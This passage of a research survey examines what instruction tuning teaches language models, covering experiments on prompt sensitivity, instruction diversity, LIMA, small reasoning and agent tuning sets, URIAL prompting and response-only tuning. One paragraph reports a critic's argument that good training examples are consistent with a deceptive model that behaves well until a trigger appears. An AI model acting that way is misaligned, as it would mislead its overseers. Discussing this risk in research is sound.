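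Kung and Peng's checks on 7-billion-parameter models, the largest they tested, support the same conclusion. LLaMA scored about 3 points lower when they trained and tested it with simplified task definitions. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it on their dataset. Simplifying the definition in the test prompt lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8. So a model tuned on varied requests did use the task description, at least when it had to write more than a label.

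### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested T0 and other models on natural language inference, a task left out of T0's tuning. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting pairs of sentences to the models. In the proper templates, they asked whether the first sentence implies the second. In the misleading ones, they asked something else, such as whether the first sentence is about sports. The irrelevant templates added an unrelated remark, and the null templates added no text.

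T0++, the version of T0 tuned on the most datasets, got 78% right with one of the proper templates. It scored the same with a template for judging whether the text was grammatical. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that correctly answered that question would have scored 52.7%. When given some examples to learn from, every model tested, including GPT-3, did as well with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. The answer words mattered more than the template. After 32 training examples, the small model ALBERT was 22 points less accurate when "yes" and "no" were swapped.

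The models did far worse with null templates, so the prompt did affect their performance. Without examples, T0 also became more sensitive to wording as its size and tuning data grew. At 3 billion parameters, T0 did no better with proper templates than with misleading or irrelevant ones. At 11 billion, it did better with proper templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones. T0++, which was tuned on more data, did better with proper templates than with every other category of template.

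People can do well even when an instruction is irrelevant, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this on paid participants, who saw two sentences with a remark about Middle English between them and chose "yes" or "no". The participants mostly treated it as an inference question and got 79% right, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Success with irrelevant prompts is therefore poor evidence that models can't read instructions, because people who can read them also succeed.

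Misleading prompts are better evidence. When the prompt asked for a different task, people usually did that task, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep doing the inference task. GPT-4 was closer to people but inconsistent. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4's answers fitted the inference task every time. The researchers had chosen sentences for which the two tasks called for opposite answers, so a model that correctly did what the prompt asked would not have given the inference answer.

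All of this evidence about prompts comes from one kind of yes-or-no question. Two sentences and a "yes" or "no" suggest a default task even to people, but requests that need a written response seldom have one so obvious.

### Repetitions with newer and larger models

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models instructions that contradict a familiar task. They asked the models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on questions that a model got right under ordinary instructions. On school reading questions, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct answer 95.7% of the time despite the instruction, compared with 4.2% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

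The trend had exceptions. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion. The mid-sized models' failure rates also depended heavily on wording. On financial sentiment, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings, so it must have followed some phrasings nearly always and others almost never.

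Farajidizaji and Raina say these models share a post-training recipe and differ mainly in size. The same kind of tuning therefore produced a large model that followed the instruction and a small one that kept answering as usual. But the small models may have understood the instruction and been unable to carry it out. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning. For multiple choice and sentiment tasks, they also took the answer from the first token, so a model had to find the right answer and avoid it in one step.

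Corrupting the tuning data of large models still does little harm. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned base models of up to 72 billion parameters on instructions with shuffled, missing, replaced or misspelt words. Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.8 on MMLU before tuning, 78.1 after tuning on clean instructions, and 78.6 after tuning on a set where every instruction was damaged.

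Most of those scores are weak evidence about following instructions, though. The MMLU prompts included five worked examples, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3 both before and after tuning on clean instructions. Scores that tuning barely improves can't show what tuning needs. TruthfulQA, which checks whether answers avoid common misconceptions and are still informative, is more useful here. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 33.5 to 60.2 when it was tuned on clean instructions, and to 61.3 when it was tuned instead on instructions with all the words in random order. The instructions evidently didn't need to be grammatical, but a shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and in Yin and colleagues' experiments the words alone helped T5-XL almost half as much as the full definition did.

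Larger size did not eliminate every failure, either. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) tested tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and accepted only the exact label as an answer. Removing the instruction to pick an option and reply with its label lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 1.9 points when the options had numbers and by 10.8 when they had Roman numerals. The models were therefore using the instruction, probably in part to get the form of the answer right. When Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels, answering with any valid label would have scored about 25% on average. The models scored 23.3% with numbers but only 13.9% with letters. Some responses may have sensibly pointed out that the options were blank instead of choosing one, but that would not explain why the models scored close to 25% with numbers.

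### Artificial tasks that vary only the diversity

Research datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether varied instructions cause generalization. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, isolated the effect of instruction variety with a string-replacement task. Each instruction is a rule $x \to y$, and the model must replace the leftmost $x$ in the input with $y$. For example, applying the rule "iss → art" to "mississippi" gives "martissippi".

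In one experiment, small GPT-2-style models were trained from scratch on a million examples, and only the number of rules those examples covered was varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples per rule. Performance changed abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalized, even with only a handful of examples per rule. These models had no pretraining, so their ability to apply unfamiliar rules must have come from this training.

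The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. When all the rules followed one pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), the models could apply new rules of that pattern but scored zero on less restricted ones. Training on a mix of three patterns fixed this, provided there were more than 500 rules. When a few rules dominated the examples, performance collapsed with 1,000 rules but hardly suffered with 10,000 or more.

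A similar change occurs in other artificial tasks without written instructions. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers went from memorizing their training tasks to generalizing as the tasks became more diverse. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) used parity problems, where the answer depends on whether a secret subset of $T$ out of $D$ bits contains an odd number of ones. The number of possible tasks grows roughly as $D^T$, but when $T = 3$, the number of training tasks needed to handle unseen ones grew only as $D \log D$.

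The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 come from tiny models trained on exact rules, so they can't be used to estimate how many instructions a chat assistant needs. But more varied instructions also help pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement. With few distinct instructions, the model learned only to copy the input when the rule did not apply, and with more it learned the whole task. In Zhang, Wang and Charton's *Only-IF* (2024), Mistral-7B became better at applying unseen algebraic rules as the number of training rules grew, with the number of examples fixed at 50,000.

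In both cases the researchers deliberately chose tasks that the pretrained model could not do well. Their results are good evidence that varied tuning can teach a model to apply unfamiliar rules. They are much weaker evidence about a request like the boiler note, where the pretrained model has seen many similar letters and the instruction does not state a rule.

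## Experiments that tune on about a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis on a chat model, LIMA. In 2025, other teams tried similarly small tuning sets for mathematical reasoning and for agents. The small sets worked surprisingly well in all three areas, but the results depended on the starting model, and most of the later teams started from one that had already been post-trained.

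### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta. Their tuning set came to about 750,000 tokens and drew on these sources:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology questions | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Stories and poems from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 |
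| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers | 200 |

The researchers took popular questions with highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, and dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. For wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, they used the title as the prompt and the article as the response. The 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions each came from a different writing task, such as summarizing or paraphrasing. When the researchers wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question first. They also included 13 harmful or offensive requests, with responses that partly or fully refused them. Three quarters of the set was lightly edited web text, much like a base model's pretraining data.

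It was hard to tell when to stop training. As training continued, the model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, which normally indicates overfitting, but ChatGPT graded its responses higher. The team therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts set aside for this.

### Comparisons with models that had more tuning

A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Reddit users wrote the other 70. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response next to another model's and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better.

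| Other model | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasized how often human judges rated LIMA's response at least as good as the other model's, which was 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. The results were similar with GPT-4 as the judge, and it chose LIMA's response over its own 19% of the time.

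Only the comparison with Alpaca isolates the tuning data, because the team trained Alpaca 65B from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples. The other models differed in both pretraining and post-training. But the Alpaca and LIMA datasets differ in quality as well as size, since an automatic process produced Alpaca's examples, while people carefully selected and wrote LIMA's. The result shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 worse ones, but not whether 52,000 good ones would do better still.

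The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, while the other six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. Forty-three of the prompts called for a kind of response, such as advice or a letter, that was related to something in the training set. To test LIMA on less familiar requests, the researchers added 13 prompts to the remaining seven. Of the 20 responses, nine were excellent and four failed. That 20% failure rate is higher than the 12% for the original 50, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance.

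### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The datasets usually had 2,000 examples, because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable.

Training on Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, gave significantly better results than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a how-to question. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too. For example, the wikiHow responses in LIMA's training set are more than three times as long on average. Quality also mattered, since the average grade fell by half a point without the filters on Stack Exchange answers. The grade stayed flat when the team increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples as much as sixteenfold.

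These findings make LIMA more consistent with the multitask experiments than the slogan "less is more" suggests. Yizhong Wang and colleagues had also found that adding examples of the same task soon stopped helping, while adding new tasks kept helping. LIMA's set covers many kinds of request, with few examples of each, and its quantity experiment only added more questions from one site. LIMA is still evidence against the belief that a chat model needs tens of thousands of examples, or preference training, before people find its answers good.

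The lack of variety hurt LIMA in conversation. All 1,000 training examples had a single prompt and a single response. In ten live conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team retrained it from the base model with 30 dialogues added, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

LIMA had not consistently followed requests that specify the structure of an answer. Adding six training examples, such as a product page with set headings, also greatly improved its responses to a few test questions of this kind. It could then write a marketing plan with the sections the user listed, although no training example was a marketing plan.

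Zhou and colleagues take the dialogue result as further evidence that pretraining supplies such abilities and that a little supervision can bring them out. That is plausible, because thirty dialogues are very few for learning to converse from nothing. But a thousand good examples had not brought out this ability reliably, so the base model did not become an assistant in a single step. It needed some examples of roughly the right kind, as one would expect on the multitask view.

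### Objections to LIMA

In *MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic called the LIMA paper misleading and its results unimpressive. One complaint was about ties. "Equal or preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of cases" sounds competitive, but judges preferred GPT-4 about three times as often as they preferred LIMA. The critic estimated how often LIMA would have won if judges had always had to choose, assuming that the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve and that they declare a tie when it is small. If LIMA wins a share $w$ of comparisons and loses a share $l$, its estimated share without ties is

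$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(w) - \Phi^{-1}(l)}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives LIMA 64% against Alpaca, 54% against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard, 34% against Claude and 29% against GPT-4. A commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available, so any real competition with it was an achievement. For the hypothesis, LIMA's losses to GPT-4 don't matter much either way, since they could come from weaker pretraining and not from too little tuning. The result against Alpaca matters more, and it survives the correction.

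The critic also objected to relying on human preference, arguing that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write code that meets a specification. Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. One commenter answered that human judgement is usually better than benchmarks, which may be badly designed or leak into training data. Another said that tests such as MMLU measure capability, which this kind of tuning is unlikely to improve. Alajrami and colleagues later found results consistent with that reply, as clean tuning barely changed MMLU scores. The reply is less convincing for tests of exact instructions, because LIMA was unreliable on structured requests until it was trained on six examples of them, and a judge choosing the better of two responses can overlook such failures. Other teams have since run benchmarks on models tuned with LIMA's data.

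The paper gives some reason to worry that the prompts were too easy, though the post did not argue this. The same team, working in two groups, wrote many of the training prompts and most of the test prompts, and it concedes that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand. If the test prompts resembled LIMA's training data, they would have favoured LIMA over Alpaca. The best answer to this worry is that LIMA met the requirements of 16 of the 20 requests that had no closely similar example in its training set.

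The post also left out a related problem. The researchers chose the final version by hand, which let their preferences influence the model through more than the thousand examples. In their defence, the usual automatic measure ranked worse versions higher, they made the choice on separate prompts, and crowd workers judged the final comparisons. But someone who trained on the same examples and stopped at an arbitrary point might get a worse model.

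The critic was most concerned with safety, which is one of the main purposes of preference training. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The researchers had chosen most of these prompts themselves and did not try them on the other models. The critic also argued that supervised tuning can't make a model safe, because any set of good examples is also consistent with a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger appears.

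In the comment thread *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a reader objected that ruling out bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. The critic replied that the hypothesis implies a small set of examples can tune a model "sufficiently", which is false, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues hadn't defined the word and might have been satisfied with 80%. The argument about deceptive characters applies as much to a million examples as to a thousand, so if it is right, it counts against supervised tuning in general and doesn't settle how much tuning a model needs.

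### Reasoning from a thousand solutions

LIMA's tasks mostly required general knowledge and a suitable style. A harder test of the hypothesis is whether tuning on a small set of examples can produce a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of steps, often checking and revising them, before it answers. OpenAI and DeepSeek had built theirs with large-scale reinforcement learning.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two of Alibaba's Qwen models could answer. From the rest they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. They then tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

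On AIME24, 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, in which a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning and made it continue. Only about 54% of the training solutions had the right answer. The team kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. The model still improved this much, so the gain can't have come mainly from the solutions being correct.

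Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME24. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the team's confidence interval for the difference from the small set ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test was too small to show whether the other 58,000 examples helped. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already present from pretraining and that tuning "just activates it", and compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise takes the result to show that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. The experiment alone can't establish this, because the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through Alibaba's post-training, which may have produced some of what the thousand examples brought out.

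In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned the same model on 817 problems they had selected from tens of millions. The model's AIME24 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Its average across ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%, while the same model tuned on 114,000 examples from another collection averaged 58.3%. As with BLOOM's tuning in English, the gain carried over to another language. The training set contained no problems in Chinese, but accuracy on CHMath, a test made from a Chinese school competition, rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

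Ye and colleagues attribute much of their success to how they selected examples. In separate experiments with 500 problems each, models tuned on well-organized solutions with frequent checks scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 than models tuned on the poorest solutions, and models tuned on competition problems scored 16 points higher than models tuned on easy ones. Muennighoff and colleagues also reported that a model tuned on a random thousand of their examples scored 36.7% on AIME24, much lower than the model tuned on the selected thousand.

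A retest casts doubt on some of these results. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged each model's scores over eight runs on every AIME24 problem. The starting model got 14.6%, LIMO 53.8% and s1 only 35.8%, about 20 points below its published score. They point out that some published scores come from a single run. The source of the solutions mattered a great deal, since a later version, s1.1, got 56.3% with reasoning from DeepSeek's model R1 in place of Gemini's. Careful choice of problems made hardly any difference, since a model they trained on 1,000 long R1 solutions, drawn at random from a range of mathematical subjects, got 55.7%.

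Sun and colleagues also trained on one subject at a time. Accuracy ranged from 51.0% with only calculus to 58.6% with only geometry, close to the result for the mixture. This differs from LIMA, where variety in the training examples mattered, possibly because a chat assistant needs many kinds of response, whereas these problems all require long, self-checking work, which a model can learn from any branch of mathematics.

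That habit wasn't enough to solve every problem. After tuning on about 1,000 examples, models solved around 90% of the problems that Sun and colleagues classed as medium, up from 14%. They solved only about 30% of the hard ones, though they kept improving with more data. They scored close to zero on the four hardest.

### Which starting model

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, dealt with part of the problem by starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. They tuned it on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model also from Alibaba, and tested it on 256 recent competition problems. It got 17.1% right after tuning on 20 solutions and 19.3% after tuning on 50. A Qwen math model more than twice its size, which was not trained for long reasoning, got 11.7%. Twenty solutions can't contain much mathematics, so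 the base model must already have had most of the necessary skills.

The result depended on which 50 solutions the model was tuned on, though. Du and colleagues asked former competition contestants to solve the same problems and record their thinking in detail. Tuning on their solutions gave 5.5%. The contestants revised their solutions three times, adding headings such as "But wait..." and working through special cases, but no version did better than the first. If tuning selects a format, that format evidently involves more than a few recognizable phrases. Putting the 20 successful solutions in the prompt, without any tuning, gave only 5.4%.

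The same examples have very different effects on different models:

- Ye and colleagues tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on LIMO's data. It reached 10.0% on AIME24, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5.
- Du and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and neither became a reasoning model by their standard.
- *BREAD* (2025) reports that tuning on s1's examples made Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters less accurate than before.

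Ye and colleagues attribute their result to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. That probably explains most of it, but both models compared were chat models, so their post-training may have differed too. Sun and colleagues note that Qwen models already tend to check their work and backtrack, while Llama models don't. A thousand examples of long reasoning would then strengthen behavior the model already had.

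These failures fit the claim that small tuning sets elicit abilities instead of creating them, but they fit equally well with the rival explanation that better pretraining makes a model learn faster. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that in models that handle both images and text, supervised tuning was especially useful for weaker models, while reinforcement learning benefited more from scale. That study compared two training methods, so it doesn't contradict the pattern in Qwen, but it is a reason not to assume that weak models never gain from a few examples.

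### Seventy-eight examples for agents

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples to train agents. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, repeating each one until they succeeded, and recorded every step. The team then tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, on the records. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model tuned instead on 10,000 examples of agents writing code scored 47.8%.

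The training set was larger than its 78 records suggest. They averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million, more than four times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples. Xiao and colleagues also chose their tasks from the two areas that AgencyBench covers. The sample query in their paper asks for a Gomoku board game built in five stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is to build a Gomoku game in stages. If that query was in the training set, part of the gain came from training on a task used in the test.

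The gains were much smaller on seven other tests of coding, tool use and scientific computing. Tuning raised GLM-4.5's average score from about 42% to 46% when the model worked in the command-line environment where the team had recorded the examples, and from 48.7% to 50.0% without that environment.

GLM-4.5 had also been through extensive post-training for reasoning, coding and tool use. This may be why 78 records were enough here, although in the *AgentBank* experiments training on 1,000 runs worked much worse than training on 50,000. LIMI is good evidence that a few long demonstrations can redirect a model already trained as an agent towards a particular kind of work, but weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

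## Experiments that leave out ordinary instruction tuning

Tuning on a thousand examples still trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Other researchers have left out part of this procedure. Some put a few examples in the prompt and never change the model's weights. Others train on responses without the requests, train on one narrow task, or replace training with a few handwritten rules. Base models do surprisingly well under most of these conditions, which suggests that they learn a good deal during pretraining about how responses relate to requests.

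### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues call their prompt URIAL. It opens with a system message that they took from Llama-2-chat. The message introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and describes the assistant as helpful, honest, well organized and free to refuse controversial requests. Three worked examples follow. One user wants to torture a friend who stole money, another plays a detective who needs a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a third asks about renewable energy. The real request comes last, under the same "Query" heading as the others. Apart from that request, the prompt is always the same and is about 1,000 tokens long.

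Lin and colleagues had noticed that base models given plain examples wrote answers that people often disliked, even when the answers contained no errors. They therefore rewrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points and a closing summary. The example refusal also expresses sympathy for the user and suggests talking to someone they trust.

They tested the prompt on 1,000 requests from existing collections. GPT-4 graded most of the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded responses to harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average of the six grades.

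| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, headings but no examples | 2.90 | not reported | 3.33 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | not reported | not reported |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Official tuned version | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the official tuning on the two stronger base models. On Llama-2-7B, it fell short mainly on safety, where it scored 4.29 and the tuned model scored 5.00. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher than the tuned model's.

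Three answers about crime and energy can't have taught the models to handle such a wide range of requests. The particular examples didn't matter much. A different set of three gave Mistral-7B almost the same average, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with only the renewable energy example. Llama-2-7B did worse (3.72) when the prompt contained plain examples chosen from a pool of 800,000 for their similarity to each request. One would expect these results if the prompt selects a format.

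The grades are partly based on qualities that the restyled answers display, such as engagement, so they probably overstate URIAL's performance a little. Lin and colleagues also found that URIAL, like other open models they tested, was weak at coding and mathematics. They suggest that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents.

### The same prompt on newer models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares URIAL with official tuning on nine base models, using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten. The table gives five of the nine comparisons.

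| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 were the only models on which URIAL gave better first answers than tuning, and they were the same two on which it had done better in Lin and colleagues' tests. Lin and colleagues had concluded that tuning matters less when the base model is well pretrained. The results for Llama 3 and GPT-4 don't fit that conclusion, but they don't refute it, because the official tuning probably improved between generations as well. A larger gap between tuned and prompted models could reflect better tuning rather than a limit of prompting. GPT-4's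 base model with three examples still gave better first answers than the tuned Llama-2-70B.

The follow-up scores are much worse, probably because each URIAL example stops after one answer. LIMA had the same weakness until its developers added 30 dialogues. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to the three examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they instead kept the original three examples and added three two-turn examples from another dataset, with a label separating the two groups. That was still a point below the tuned version.

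Adding single-turn examples improved first answers up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then made little difference. Searching for good examples worked better than simply adding more. Adding three found this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench to 7.81, but the researchers had chosen them by their effect on that same benchmark. The gains on a second benchmark were smaller and less consistent.

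The official models were tuned on far more data than any prompt can hold, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using the same examples either in the prompt or for tuning. On first answers, the two methods were about equal for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. But tuning was clearly better on follow-ups for both models, even though all the examples were single-turn. Adding more examples improved follow-up answers when they were used for tuning but worsened them when they were in the prompt.

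That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompting and tuning simply select the same format. A model seems to copy the pattern in its prompt closely, including that each conversation ends after one answer, whereas tuning seems to give it a more general tendency to answer. Long reasoning may be similar, since Du and colleagues' 20 solutions helped Qwen2.5-32B far more when used for tuning than when placed in the prompt.

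### What the prompt contributes

Some of URIAL's success comes from how the program picks each token. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, after penalizing tokens that had already appeared. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the settings, especially on how much randomness they allowed, while the tuned model's score hardly changed. So one effect of tuning is to make good responses probable enough that random sampling seldom strays from them. In a base model, a decent answer may be among the most likely continuations, but sampling a single bad token can still prevent the model from producing it.

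Zhao and colleagues also took the examples apart. These are the first-answer scores when they used URIAL's three examples:

| Content of the examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

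Nearly all the benefit of the examples in the prompt came from their answers. Removing the questions barely lowered the models' scores, so the models didn't need the prompt to show which kind of answer suits which question. Mismatched pairs of questions and answers, however, led to lower scores than no examples at all. The questions helped more in a longer prompt. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.98 with answers alone and 7.81 with full pairs.

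### Matching a tuned model's answers and scores

A good grade doesn't show that a prompted base model gives the same answer as its tuned version. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 434 questions about disputed subjects and 50 other open-ended questions. They compared two answers by the words they share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of word stems in the answers, the similarity is

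$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two answers by Llama 2's chat model to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34 on the open-ended questions and 0.36 on the disputed ones. The researchers then drew five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one closest to the chat model's answer. With their best prompt, the similarity was 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones. They concluded that tuning captures the useful part of a base model's behaviour but does not extend it.

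The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of five attempts against an average. More importantly, the best prompt included a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. The model had to expand the summary in the right style, but it didn't have to decide what the answer should contain. When a question is vague or disputed, deciding this is a large part of following the user's intent.

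Lake and colleagues also compared the content of answers given without such hints. On disputed questions, the base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. Base model answers that contained something the chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful. Tuning therefore seems to have discarded poor material and combined points that the base model made in separate answers. Those points evidently came from pretraining. The preference for combining them in one balanced answer is harder to trace to pretraining, since the base model seldom gave such answers unprompted.

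Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared scores on research tasks instead of wording. They tuned 90 models, all versions of Llama 2 or Mistral-7B, mostly on FLAN-style data, and asked whether a tuned model does well on the same tasks as its base model with worked examples in the prompt. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated, and the researchers conclude that pretraining data limits both kinds of model. The details for Llama-2-13B are less uniform than that suggests:

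| Task | Chance | Base model with examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference, in the tuning data) | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (inference, not in the tuning data) | 50 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SocialIQA (social reasoning, no related tuning) | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction (no related tuning) | 20 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (no related tuning) | 14 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

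On tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, tuning did no better than a few examples in the prompt, and when the base model failed a task even with examples, the tuned model failed it too. Inference tasks were an exception. On QNLI, which was not in the training set, the base model was close to guessing even with examples, and the tuned model scored ten points higher. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tuned a model on many kinds of task but no inference. It scored 51.2% on MNLI, another inference test, compared with 41.5% for the base model with examples. FLAN had shown the same pattern on ANLI, where tuning on other tasks helped and examples didn't.

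A correlation between the scores can't establish a limit. Some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, so the scores would rise and fall together even if tuning had taught something new on every task. The results on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence of a limit, but they cover only modest tuning, with 20,000 examples per model.

### Tuning on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the responses from LIMA's 1,030 training examples after deleting the requests, which seem to be the most necessary information. This method, called response tuning, raises only $p(y)$, the probability of a response $y$ after an empty request, whereas instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given a request $x$. A model trained on responses alone might learn from a polite letter that assistants write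 polite letters, but no training example includes a request for one.

They tested two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, each against a copy of itself tuned on LIMA's full pairs. A model judge picked the better response to each request, with a correction for length. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The table includes their other experiments, in which they trained on pairs from one narrow task or did no training.

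| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuning on LIMA's responses | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuning on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Tuning on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuning on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuning on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuning on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

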